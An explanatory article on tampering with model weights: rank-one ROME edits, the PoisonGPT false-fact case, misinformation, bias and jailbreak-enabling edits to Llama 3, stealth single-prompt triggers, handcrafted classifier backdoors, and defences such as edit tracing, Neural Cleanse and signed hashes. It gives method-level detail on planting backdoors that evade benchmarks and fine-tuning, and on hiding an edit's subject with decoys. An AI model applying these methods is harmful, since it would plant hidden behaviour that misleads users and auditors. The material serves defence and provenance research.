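# Small weight edits that pass behavioral tests, and the case for cryptographic provenance

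## Weight files, planted behavior and the three ways to check a model

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model computes. Anyone who can write to the file can change them. Weight tampering means changing the weights to plant a behavior that the model's users did not ask for, such as a false answer to one question or a hidden command that makes the model misbehave. Research on planted behavior began with corrupted training data. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces it to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them, so that the trained classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Later researchers changed the weights directly, without any training.

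Training is expensive, so many organizations download a model or pay a contractor to train one. They then have to decide whether to trust a weight file that nobody can understand by reading it.

### What a weight file holds

Safetensors, a widely used format for model weights, has a simple layout. According to mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files*, the first eight bytes give the size of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The rest of the file is raw numbers, end to end. One array in the example is named "fc.weight" and has the shape 10 × 784. Its 7,840 numbers take up about 31 kilobytes at four bytes each, and it would suit a layer that takes an image of 28 × 28 pixels and produces a score for each of ten classes. A language model has more and larger arrays of the same kind. Seven billion weights at two bytes each fill 14 gigabytes. The header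 does not record which numbers produce which behavior, and the model's producer usually does not know.

A model also needs code to run it, and Microsoft separates tampering with the code from tampering with the weights. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and ordinary scanners look for it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* presents safetensors as a safe alternative to pickle, an older format that can run a program when someone loads the file. "Safe" refers only to loading the file, which can still hold any weights, including ones chosen by an attacker.

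Each two-dimensional array is a matrix, and a layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a vector, by that matrix. To compute each output, the layer multiplies the entries in one row of the matrix by the matching input numbers and adds up the products. This is written y = Wx, where W is the matrix, x the input and y the output. The layer usually adds a constant (the bias) to each output and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the input to the next layer.

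A toy mail filter shows what one changed entry can do. Its input is three counts from a message: friendly words, sales words, and occurrences of one very rare word. The filter computes two scores and picks the higher.

| | friendly words | sales words | rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| score for "legitimate" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| score for "spam" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A message with one friendly word and three sales words scores 2 for legitimate and 6 for spam, so the filter blocks it. Suppose an attacker changes the top right entry from 0 to 9. The same message still scores 2 and 6, but adding the rare word once raises the legitimate score to 11 and leaves the spam score at 6, so the filter lets the message through. The attacker has changed only one of the six numbers, and the output is identical for every message without the rare word.

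If the attacker adds a matrix D to the weights W, the output for an input x becomes (W + D)x = Wx + Dx, so the edit changes the output by exactly Dx. The attacker needs a D that makes Dx close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for chosen ones. The simplest such D is a column vector u times a row vector v. The output then changes by u times the dot product of v and x, so v determines which inputs are affected and u determines how their outputs change.

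In real networks, unlike in the mail filter, vectors overlap, so an edit aimed at one input slightly affects others. A well-chosen bias can remove much of this effect, because a neuron that outputs zero below some threshold ignores small overlaps. Networks also have considerable spare capacity. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin observe in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that some neurons respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns and contribute little to the final output of a model without a backdoor. An attacker can take over those neurons with little effect on the rest of the model's behavior.

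### Backdoors, triggers and two percentages

A weight edit changes some of a model's weights directly, without retraining. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The trigger is whatever marks those inputs, such as the rare word in the mail filter, a pattern of pixels or a small change to the input. An edit can work without a special trigger. PoisonGPT, an open language model with one false fact written into it, gave its wrong answer to a plain question on the subject. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through training, without editing the weights directly.

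Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and by the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. The original model labels 940 correctly and the edited model labels 935 correctly, so clean accuracy falls from 94% to 93.5%. The attacker then adds the trigger to the 900 images outside the target class, and the edited model assigns 882 of them to that class, an attack success rate of 98%.

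Someone who runs only the ordinary test and can't run the original model on the same images has no reason to suspect the 93.5% accuracy. The sampling error of a 1,000-image test at this accuracy is about 0.75 percentage points, which is larger than the edit's effect on accuracy.

### Where the attacker stands

What a defender can detect depends heavily on when the attacker got to the weights.

An attacker may alter the file after its release by breaking into a download server, a company's internal storage or the machine that runs the model. The producer's original still exists, and the altered file differs from it.

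An attacker can also, without breaking into anything, download an open model, edit it and publish the result, perhaps under a name that resembles the producer's. An original exists here too, but the victim may never think to look for it. This kind of attack is harder to police because people routinely publish modified copies of well-known models.

An insider at the producer can make the same edit before release. The released file then already contains the edit, and no clean public original exists. Hong and colleagues study a closely related case, in which a customer hires a contractor to train a model and the contractor, acting as the producer, returns one with a backdoor.

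An attacker in the last position corrupts the training and never touches the finished weights. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training set. Large training sets sometimes come as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In code poisoning, the attacker changes the training program so that even clean data produces a backdoored model. NIST also describes an attack that lowers a model's accuracy on selected classes by manipulating the random choices made in training. The attacker may have no connection with the producer, who then releases a corrupted model in good faith.

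The literature's terminology is inconsistent. NIST uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, while Microsoft uses it for hidden behavior that an attacker embeds during training.

### Three ways to check

A behavioral test is any check that runs the model on inputs and judges the outputs, benchmarks included. Such tests work well against crude damage. NIST says that defenders can usually detect poisoning meant to ruin a model's general performance, because standard metrics fall sharply. A backdoor doesn't affect those metrics, so the tester has to find the trigger. Blind guessing is hopeless even for short triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years. The tester would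 also have to recognize the bad output, which is easy if it is an insult but hard if it is subtly insecure code.

Weight inspection examines a model's weights or its activations, the intermediate values computed between input and output. Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger. Others train a second model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which according to NIST can require training thousands of example networks. According to NIST's survey, researchers designed most of these defenses for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, and the defenses have trouble with subtler triggers. A more basic difficulty, which the survey cites from Khaddaj and colleagues, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A network that reacts strongly to a rare pattern may simply have learned its task. Every inspection method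 therefore depends on an assumption about what tampering looks like, and an attacker who knows that assumption can try to work around it.

Comparing the file with a reference copy, the exact file that the producer released, requires no such guess. The defender checks whether the two files match bit for bit, so any weight edit fails, regardless of its size or effect. But harmless changes fail too. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory alters nearly every number in the file.

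### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash lets a user check a 14-gigabyte file without downloading a second copy from a trusted source to compare it with. The hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from the file. NIST's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* describes a hash algorithm as one that maps a message of any length to a digest of fixed length. The common algorithm SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The producer publishes the digest, the user computes it again from the downloaded file, and the two should match.

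Many files must share each digest, since there are far more files than digests. Security rests on nobody being able to find them. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second preimage resistance: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
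- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance sound alike, but they stop different attackers. Someone who alters a file after release must match the producer's existing digest, which requires a second preimage. An insider who prepares the release can choose both files, so they can look for a collision between a clean file to show auditors and a backdoored one to ship. Finding a collision takes much less work. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, which means an attack takes about 2^128 steps. Against second preimages, the rating is 256 bits minus a correction that grows with the length of the file. For a 14-gigabyte file the correction is about 28 bits, which leaves roughly 228. Both attacks are far beyond practical reach. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits against collisions,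 and a producer has no good reason to use it here.

A digest is only as trustworthy as the place it came from. If it is stored on the same server as the weights, an attacker who can replace the weights can replace the digest too. Digital signatures address this problem by using a secret key, which the producer holds, and a matching public key, which the producer publishes. The producer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message, in practice usually a digest, and anyone with the public key can check it. Users rely on unforgeability, which means that without the secret key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. The user still has to get the right public key once, and the producer has to keep the secret key from leaking.

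Signatures are only assumed to be unforgeable, and recent events give some reason to doubt that assumption. If someone learned to forge a producer's signatures, an edited weight file could pass as genuine. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many public-key schemes cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US government guidance that 256-bit elliptic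 curves, which many signature schemes use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the government already recommended larger keys before the discovery. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from March 15, 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a signature scheme based on one of these curves. A post-quantum scheme is therefore a better choice for anyone who starts signing weight files now.

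### An unaltered file and a safe one

People often confuse whether a downloaded model is the file its producer released with whether that file is safe. Hashes and signatures are an extremely reliable way to check that the file is the one the producer released, as long as the cryptography holds and the user has the right key. But they don't show whether it is safe, because a producer can sign a backdoored model and the signature will still be valid.

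Comparing a model with a reference copy exposes an edit made after release. It also exposes an altered copy if the user knows whose original to compare it with. But if an insider or someone who corrupted the training planted a backdoor, the two copies match because the reference copy contains the backdoor too. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after users fine-tuned the models (trained them further for their own purposes) or gave them additional safety training.

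A failed comparison also doesn't show that a file is dangerous, since the file may be an honest conversion or an old version. To judge safety, the user can rely on behavioral tests and weight inspection, with the weaknesses described above, or on evidence about how the producer made the file. A record of who produced a file, from what and by what process is called its provenance. A signature on the finished weights establishes only who produced them. Hong and colleagues, who expect no complete defense against handcrafted backdoors, want contractors to supply the rest as well by attaching a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed computation.

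## PoisonGPT: one false fact written into an open model

In July 2023 the security company Mithril Security put an edited copy of GPT-J-6B on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. GPT-J-6B is a language model with six billion weights from the open research group EleutherAI. The edited copy answered most questions as the original did, but it falsely named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, as the first person to land on the moon.

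*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, illustrates the attack with an imaginary school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The school downloads what it takes to be EleutherAI's model and passes the false answer on to its students. To make the mistake plausible, Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the edited copy under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". They conceded that this part is easy to defend against. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the trick works only on someone who misreads or mistypes it. Their main claim was that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. They ran the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy.

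Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly disclosed its contents. By then, people had downloaded the model over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page had warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit, and that nobody was likely to have used it in production.

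### Where a language model looks up a fact

Mithril used an existing editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to know where a language model stores a fact, and they built the editor to test their answer.

A model of this kind keeps one vector for each token it reads, and every layer updates those vectors. One part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

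Meng and colleagues ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times to find which parts of the model matter for a fact. In the first run, they saved every intermediate vector. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector. If the model then answers "Seattle" again, that vector carries much of the fact.

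They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring a vector just before the answer helped, as expected. But restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped, and there the MLPs mattered much more than attention. They proposed that the middle MLPs look up what the model knows about a subject when it reaches the end of the subject's name.

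### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME changes the second matrix, W, of a single middle MLP. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a key-value store. The input vector is a key, k, that identifies the subject, and the output, Wk, is a value that encodes facts about that subject. If the columns of a matrix K are all the keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V. The editor wants to give one key a new value and disturb the other pairs as little as possible.

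The editor first finds the key, k\*, by feeding the model several short random texts that end with the subject and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. Huynh and Hardouin used the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject.

The editor then searches for the new value, v\*, an output vector that would make the model complete the prompt with the chosen answer, here "Yuri Gagarin". The model's weights stay fixed during the search, which adjusts the vector in small steps that each make the answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

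The last step writes the pair into the matrix. The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k\* = v\* exactly, and among all matrices that do, it should have the smallest squared error on the old pairs. The old matrix had the smallest squared error without any such condition, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The condition adds one term to that equation, with an unknown vector Λ:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update, and the condition W′k\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

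W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 XL, the edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

The change to W is again a column vector times a row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

### A worked example

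Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the layer returns its input unchanged. Let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Before the edit Wk\* = (1, 0), so the required change is v\* − Wk\* = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1, 1). Adding Λ times the row (1, 0) to W gives

| W′ | first input | second input |
|---|---|---|
| first output | 0 | 0 |
| second output | 1 | 1 |

The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 1). The input (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), because it has no overlap with the key. The input (0.6, 0.8) used to produce itself and now produces (0, 1.4). Its overlap with the key is 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change.

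The matrix C is meant to reduce this kind of damage. An identity C corresponds to a sample of text in which the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each appeared once. Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) also appeared 99 times. With the new C, (0.6, 0.8) receives less than 0.01 of the change, but (0, 1), which the first edit did not touch, now produces about (0.74, 0.26). The edit protects the common input but changes a rare one, which helps an attacker because testers are also more likely to try common inputs.

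### How far the edit spreads

Meng and colleagues measured how far an edit spreads with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 99.9% of direct prompts and 99.1% of rephrased ones. They also tested neighbors, which are other subjects for which the original answer is correct. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a neighbor prompt might ask which city the Louvre is in. GPT-J gave the true answer the higher probability on 83.0% of neighbor prompts before an edit and 78.9% after it. This loss of about four points from editing one fact is small but not negligible.

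Some of the side effects are easier to see in the text the models write. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described Loch Lomond as part of the island's surroundings. After an edit credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that the company had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact stated with Seattle first need separate edits. Huynh and Hardouin attached their false fact to a description of the first man on the moon, so a question that starts from Neil Armstrong may still get the true answer. A history teacher who asked both ways would have a good chance of catching the contradiction.

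*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter test for spread, a version of CounterFact that places the edited statement before each neighbor prompt to see whether mentioning the edit makes the next answer wrong. The test is useful to someone developing an editor, but a defender can't run it without already knowing what the attacker changed.

### What the ToxiGen score is worth

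Whether a benchmark detects an edit depends on which questions it includes. Meng and colleagues encountered this problem a year before PoisonGPT. On zsRE, an older question set, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly both before and after a ROME edit. They warned that this score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because the questions cover a wide range of facts and the damage is mostly to neighboring ones.

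ToxiGen is an even stranger choice, because it tests whether a model can recognize subtle hate speech. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes a dataset of over 274,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign. A model that names Gagarin, or anyone else, as the person who landed on the moon could get the same score. The 0.1% difference is decent evidence that the edit did not wreck the model, but it is no evidence that a history test would miss the false fact.

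*DisarmRAG* (2025), a paper on poisoning the search component of AI systems, overstates this result. It cites PoisonGPT for the claim that such edits pass "standard benchmarks" with a loss of accuracy below 0.1%, but Huynh and Hardouin reported a difference of 0.1% on a single benchmark.

Mithril's post also promotes AICert, a planned product for proving how a model was trained, and invites readers to join its waiting list. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, agreed with Mithril that provenance matters, but told Vice that the company's framing served as an advertisement. She thought the stunt mainly showed how little producers document their training data.

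The commercial interest does not make the edit any less real, since ROME's code is public. It may explain why Huynh and Hardouin went straight from the edit to proof of training. EleutherAI's original was still on its own page, and anyone who compared the two files would have found the change without knowing anything about how either came to be. (A signature would not have helped a user who trusted the wrong account, because a look-alike account can sign its own files.)

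### The arithmetic of rare behaviors

The general argument against benchmarks is better than Mithril's experiment. Suppose a planted behavior appears on a fraction p of the inputs from which a tester draws. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a tester who runs 10,000 tests misses the behavior about 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about three million tests.

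Meanwhile a service that handles a million such questions a day will give the bad answer about once a day.

The chance of catching the edit depends on p, however, and p depends on the test as much as on the edit. The moon question never comes up in ToxiGen, so p is zero and no number of tests would help. On a history quiz in which one question in a thousand concerns the first moon landing, a random sample of 10,000 questions would miss the edit less than once in 20,000 attempts. Mithril chose a famous fact so that readers would see at once that the answer was wrong, which also makes this about the easiest kind of edit to catch. A real attacker would pick something that few people check, such as a drug interaction or the address of a software package.

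### Misinformation, bias and the wrong benchmark

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested 1,025 false biomedical statements, using rank-one updates to a single MLP layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. This is what we would expect, because perplexity averages over a lot of text unrelated to the edited fact.

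However, the false facts had wider effects. After Han and colleagues taught a model that aspirin treats cancer, it wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy. They count this as a success because it suggests that the model has absorbed the claim and doesn't just repeat a sentence. But it also gives testers more chances to notice that something is wrong. In another experiment, they edited Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to associate sensitive topics such as crime with a compliant opening to its reply. The success rate of attempts to get around its safety training rose from 2% to 58%. An edit can therefore change how a model responds to many requests, as well as what it says about one drug.

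*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison. It tests three methods on five models of seven or eight billion weights: ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, and putting the false statement in the prompt. The prompt method often worked best, but it changes no weights, so an attacker who can only publish a file cannot use it.

ROME's success varied with the model and the type of claim. On Llama 3, 90% of edits with commonsense misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, made the model give the false answer to a direct question, and 70% did so when the question was rephrased. For obscure claims full of technical terms, the figures were 52% and 47%. On Alpaca, an older model, the success rate was only 45% even for direct questions about commonsense claims. These results are much weaker than the near-perfect scores on CounterFact.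 The difference may be partly due to scoring, because Meng and colleagues only required the false answer to become more probable than the true one, while Chen and colleagues required the model to give the false answer.

Chen and colleagues also injected single biased sentences, such as one saying that the poor performer in math is female. They then asked questions whose only fair answer is that there isn't enough information, and counted how often the model gave a biased answer instead. Each row of the table shows their averages over five ROME edits to Llama 3. The bias rows all show results after the injection of one sentence about gender.

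| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | before | after one biased sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| NaturalQuestions, general knowledge (accuracy) | 35.8% | 35.9% |
| NLI, drawing inferences from text (accuracy) | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| biased answers about gender | 63.8% | 86.4% |
| biased answers about race | 29.6% | 51.1% |
| biased answers about religion | 68.0% | 76.0% |
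| biased answers about sexual orientation | 59.9% | 76.0% |
| biased answers about disability | 78.7% | 77.6% |

The accuracy rows show that the edits are stealthy on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which is a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that editing attacks are highly stealthy. In the rows below, editing in a sentence about girls and math raised the rate of biased answers about race by more than 21 points. A tester who had the original model's scores and ran an ordinary fairness benchmark could hardly overlook that increase. Without those scores, the edit would be harder to notice, because the unedited model already gave biased answers to most of the questions about gender.

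### Edits that fire on one prompt

A ROME edit shifts the representation of every input that overlaps the key, as in the worked example. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that each such edit "pollutes the latent representation of every input" and propose a method with a threshold.

The method overwrites the neuron with the smallest incoming weights in a chosen layer. It replaces those weights with a detector for one prompt, the trigger. The neuron then gives a strong output only when the vector entering the layer points in almost the same direction as it does at the end of the trigger, and an output close to zero otherwise. The method also replaces the neuron's outgoing weights with a vector that makes the model produce the attacker's answer. The attacker needs a few runs of the model and no training data, and a laptop is often enough.

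Sutton and colleagues prove a bound on how often some other prompt will set off the detector by accident. In the simplest case, every vector has length one. With the threshold they used, the detector then fires on vectors within about 5.7 degrees of the trigger. If two random prompts both set it off, they must therefore lie within about 11.5 degrees of each other. Let q be the probability that two random prompts are that close. The probability that both set off the detector is the square of the probability that one does, and it cannot exceed q. A random prompt therefore sets off the detector with probability at most √q.

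Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as n = −1 − log₂ q, so the bound becomes 2^(−(1+n)/2). When a model's vectors spread into more directions, n is higher and an edit can be more selective. At n = 39, the bound is about one in a million.

A second theorem covers a tester who has written the test prompts in advance. The attacker picks the trigger at random, such as by adding typos to a question or putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence in front of it. Each fixed test prompt then sets off the detector with at most the same probability, where n now describes the spread of the possible triggers. If that n were 39, a suite of 10,000 prompts would have at most about a 1% chance of containing any that set off the detector. The theorem does not cover a tester who designs prompts after reading the weights.

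In experiments on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Mamba (which has a different architecture), Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt from the same set activated the new neuron. In early layers, more of the other prompts activated it because n is low there, as the theory predicts.

An edit that responds to one exact prompt is nearly useless for spreading a false fact, because students will word the question in their own way. It suits an attacker who can supply the trigger, perhaps by hiding it in a document that the model will read. A ROME edit, by contrast, reaches people who have never heard of the attacker, but it also disturbs neighboring facts. Sutton and colleagues point out that the damage could be much worse than a wrong answer if the model can run code or write to a database.

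### Traces in the edited matrix

ROME edits are easier to find in a model's weights than in its answers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict the planted answer from the edited matrix, without the question or the original matrix. For ROME edits to GPT-J, it was correct 97.6% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on kinds of facts absent from its training. Its training data included 600 edited versions of the same matrix. Someone who has the original model can easily produce these, but it is less clear how a defender without it would.

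They could often undo an edit as well. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and a ROME edit tends to be among the largest. Removing the 14 largest pieces from the edited GPT-J matrix restored the original next word in 80% of cases and left the false answer in about 2%. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, the best recovery rate was only 63%.

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weight matrix from the edited one. By the derivation above, (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so every row of (W′ − W)C is a multiple of the key. Sun, Luo and colleagues use this to identify the edited subject in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026). They compute the product, run a list of candidate subjects through the original model, and pick the ones whose keys match. On Llama 3 they recovered over 99% of the subjects, provided that the list included them.

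Sun and colleagues were concerned about privacy. A company might use editing to remove someone's phone number from a model, and an attacker with both versions could then work out whose number it was. The same calculation, run on the two GPT-J files, would have shown an investigator that the edit was about the moon landing. But Sun and colleagues also describe a way to hide an edit's subject, though not the fact that the file has changed, by mixing decoys into the update so that the wrong candidates match.

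## Handcrafted backdoors: a trigger built into an image classifier without training

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing, whereas a backdoor makes an image classifier misclassify only images that contain the trigger. Attackers had mostly planted such backdoors through training until Hong and colleagues showed how to do it by directly setting a trained classifier's weights, layer by layer.

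Other researchers had already planted backdoors by altering weights, but they let a search program choose the changes. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (2018) describes searching altered copies of a network for one that accepts chosen impostors and otherwise performs as before. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient descent, the usual training method, and keeps every weight close to its original value. Hong and colleagues instead worked out what each changed weight should do.

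The attacker needs the model's weights and 50 to 250 images similar to the training data, but not the training data itself. The attack adds no layers and runs on a laptop.

### Logic gates made from neurons

A neuron outputs zero when its weighted inputs and bias add up to less than zero, so an attacker can make it act as a logic gate by choosing the right weights and bias. Suppose every input is 0 or 1. A weight of −1 and a bias of 1 make a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 make an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

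Two such neurons can detect a tiny trigger, a black pixel (0) to the left of a white one (1). The NOT neuron inverts the left pixel, and the AND neuron combines the result with the right pixel.

| left pixel | right pixel | NOT neuron | AND neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A large weight from the AND neuron to the score of the attacker's class completes the backdoor. A single neuron can also act as an OR gate, which together with the earlier gates can express any logical condition on the input.

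Building in a trigger by hand is easy in an untrained network, but in a trained one the neurons already contribute to its predictions, so changing them can lower accuracy on clean inputs. Small changes may be lost if the user fine-tunes the model or adds noise to its weights, while large ones may be noticeable to someone who inspects the weights.

### A path through a trained network

The simplest case is a fully connected network, in which each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. The attacker sets one neuron's output to zero, measures accuracy on the sample images, and repeats this for every neuron. Any neuron whose removal does not reduce accuracy is a candidate for the backdoor.

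The attacker then runs each image with and without the trigger and compares the candidates' activations. Hong and colleagues fit one bell curve to each neuron's activations on clean images and another to its activations on triggered images. They define the neuron's separation as 1 minus the area where the curves overlap, and pick the 3–10% of neurons in each layer with the greatest separation.

The curves still overlap too much, so the attacker strengthens the weights connecting the chosen neurons in one layer to those in the next. Where clean images produce the higher activation, the attacker also flips the weights' signs. The attacker continues until the separation reaches 0.99, which for two curves of equal width puts their averages about 5.2 standard deviations apart. No altered weight may exceed the layer's largest original weight.

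The attacker next sets a neuron's bias to −μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations on clean images and k is usually between 1 and 3. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias. Suppose the neuron's activations average 2 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and average 6 on triggered images. With k = 2, the bias is −3, so the neuron outputs zero on about 98% of clean images and about 3 on a typical triggered one.

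The guard bias also protects the backdoor against fine-tuning. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the model's error. While a neuron outputs zero, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the error, so training on clean images leaves those weights mostly unchanged.

Finally, the attacker increases the weights that connect the chosen neurons in the last hidden layer to the target class's score. To pick a different target, the attacker only has to change these weights.

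Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter responds most strongly where the image matches its pattern. The attacker therefore overwrites some filters in the first layer, typically one to three, with a copy of the trigger. In each later layer, the attacker overwrites filters with the average difference between the previous layer's outputs on triggered and clean images. Hong and colleagues could alter about 90% of the filters, one at a time, with a loss of accuracy below 5%, so the attacker has many filters to choose from.

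For deeper networks, the attacker also changes the trigger, adjusting its pixels in 50 small steps so that it strongly affects a chosen layer. The attacker then edits only the layers after that one. This makes the backdoor much easier to insert, but the attacker has less control over what the trigger looks like.

### Results on four datasets

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and PubFigs (faces of public figures). They used four types of network and, for most of them, 4 × 4 pixel triggers in the lower right corner of the image. For each model, the table gives the range across the triggers they report.

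| network and dataset | original accuracy | accuracy after the edit | attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 97% | 94–95% | 100% |
| fully connected, SVHN | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% |
| small convolutional, SVHN | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% |
| small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| InceptionResNetV1, PubFigs | 98% | 99% | 99% |

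Accuracy fell by at most about three points, and the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images. The edit took a few minutes on the small networks and an hour on the face recognizer. Poisoning 5–20% of the training data produced similar success rates but needed far more examples. On CIFAR-10, it needed at least 1,000 images, while 50 were enough for the handcrafted attack.

The evidence is more limited for the two deepest networks. Hong and colleagues report only one trigger for each, a watermark, and had to adjust its pixels to suit the network. The face recognizer did not respond to small patterns in the corner because none of its training photos had a face there.

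### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. For each label, their program searches for the smallest patch that, when added to clean images, makes the model give that label to more than 99% of them. In a digit classifier without a backdoor, this should take a large patch for any label. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for one label, a much smaller patch will work for that label.

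The program flags a label if its patch is unusually small, meaning more than two units of normal spread below the median patch size. To calculate this unit, it finds how far each patch size is from the median, takes the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.4826.

Suppose the patches for ten digits have sizes 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 88, 92 and 96. The median is 81, the median distance from it is 7, and one unit is about 10.4. The smallest patch is 6.6 units below the median, so the program flags its label. If a bigger trigger increases the smallest patch from 12 to 62, that patch is 1.8 units below the median, and the model passes.

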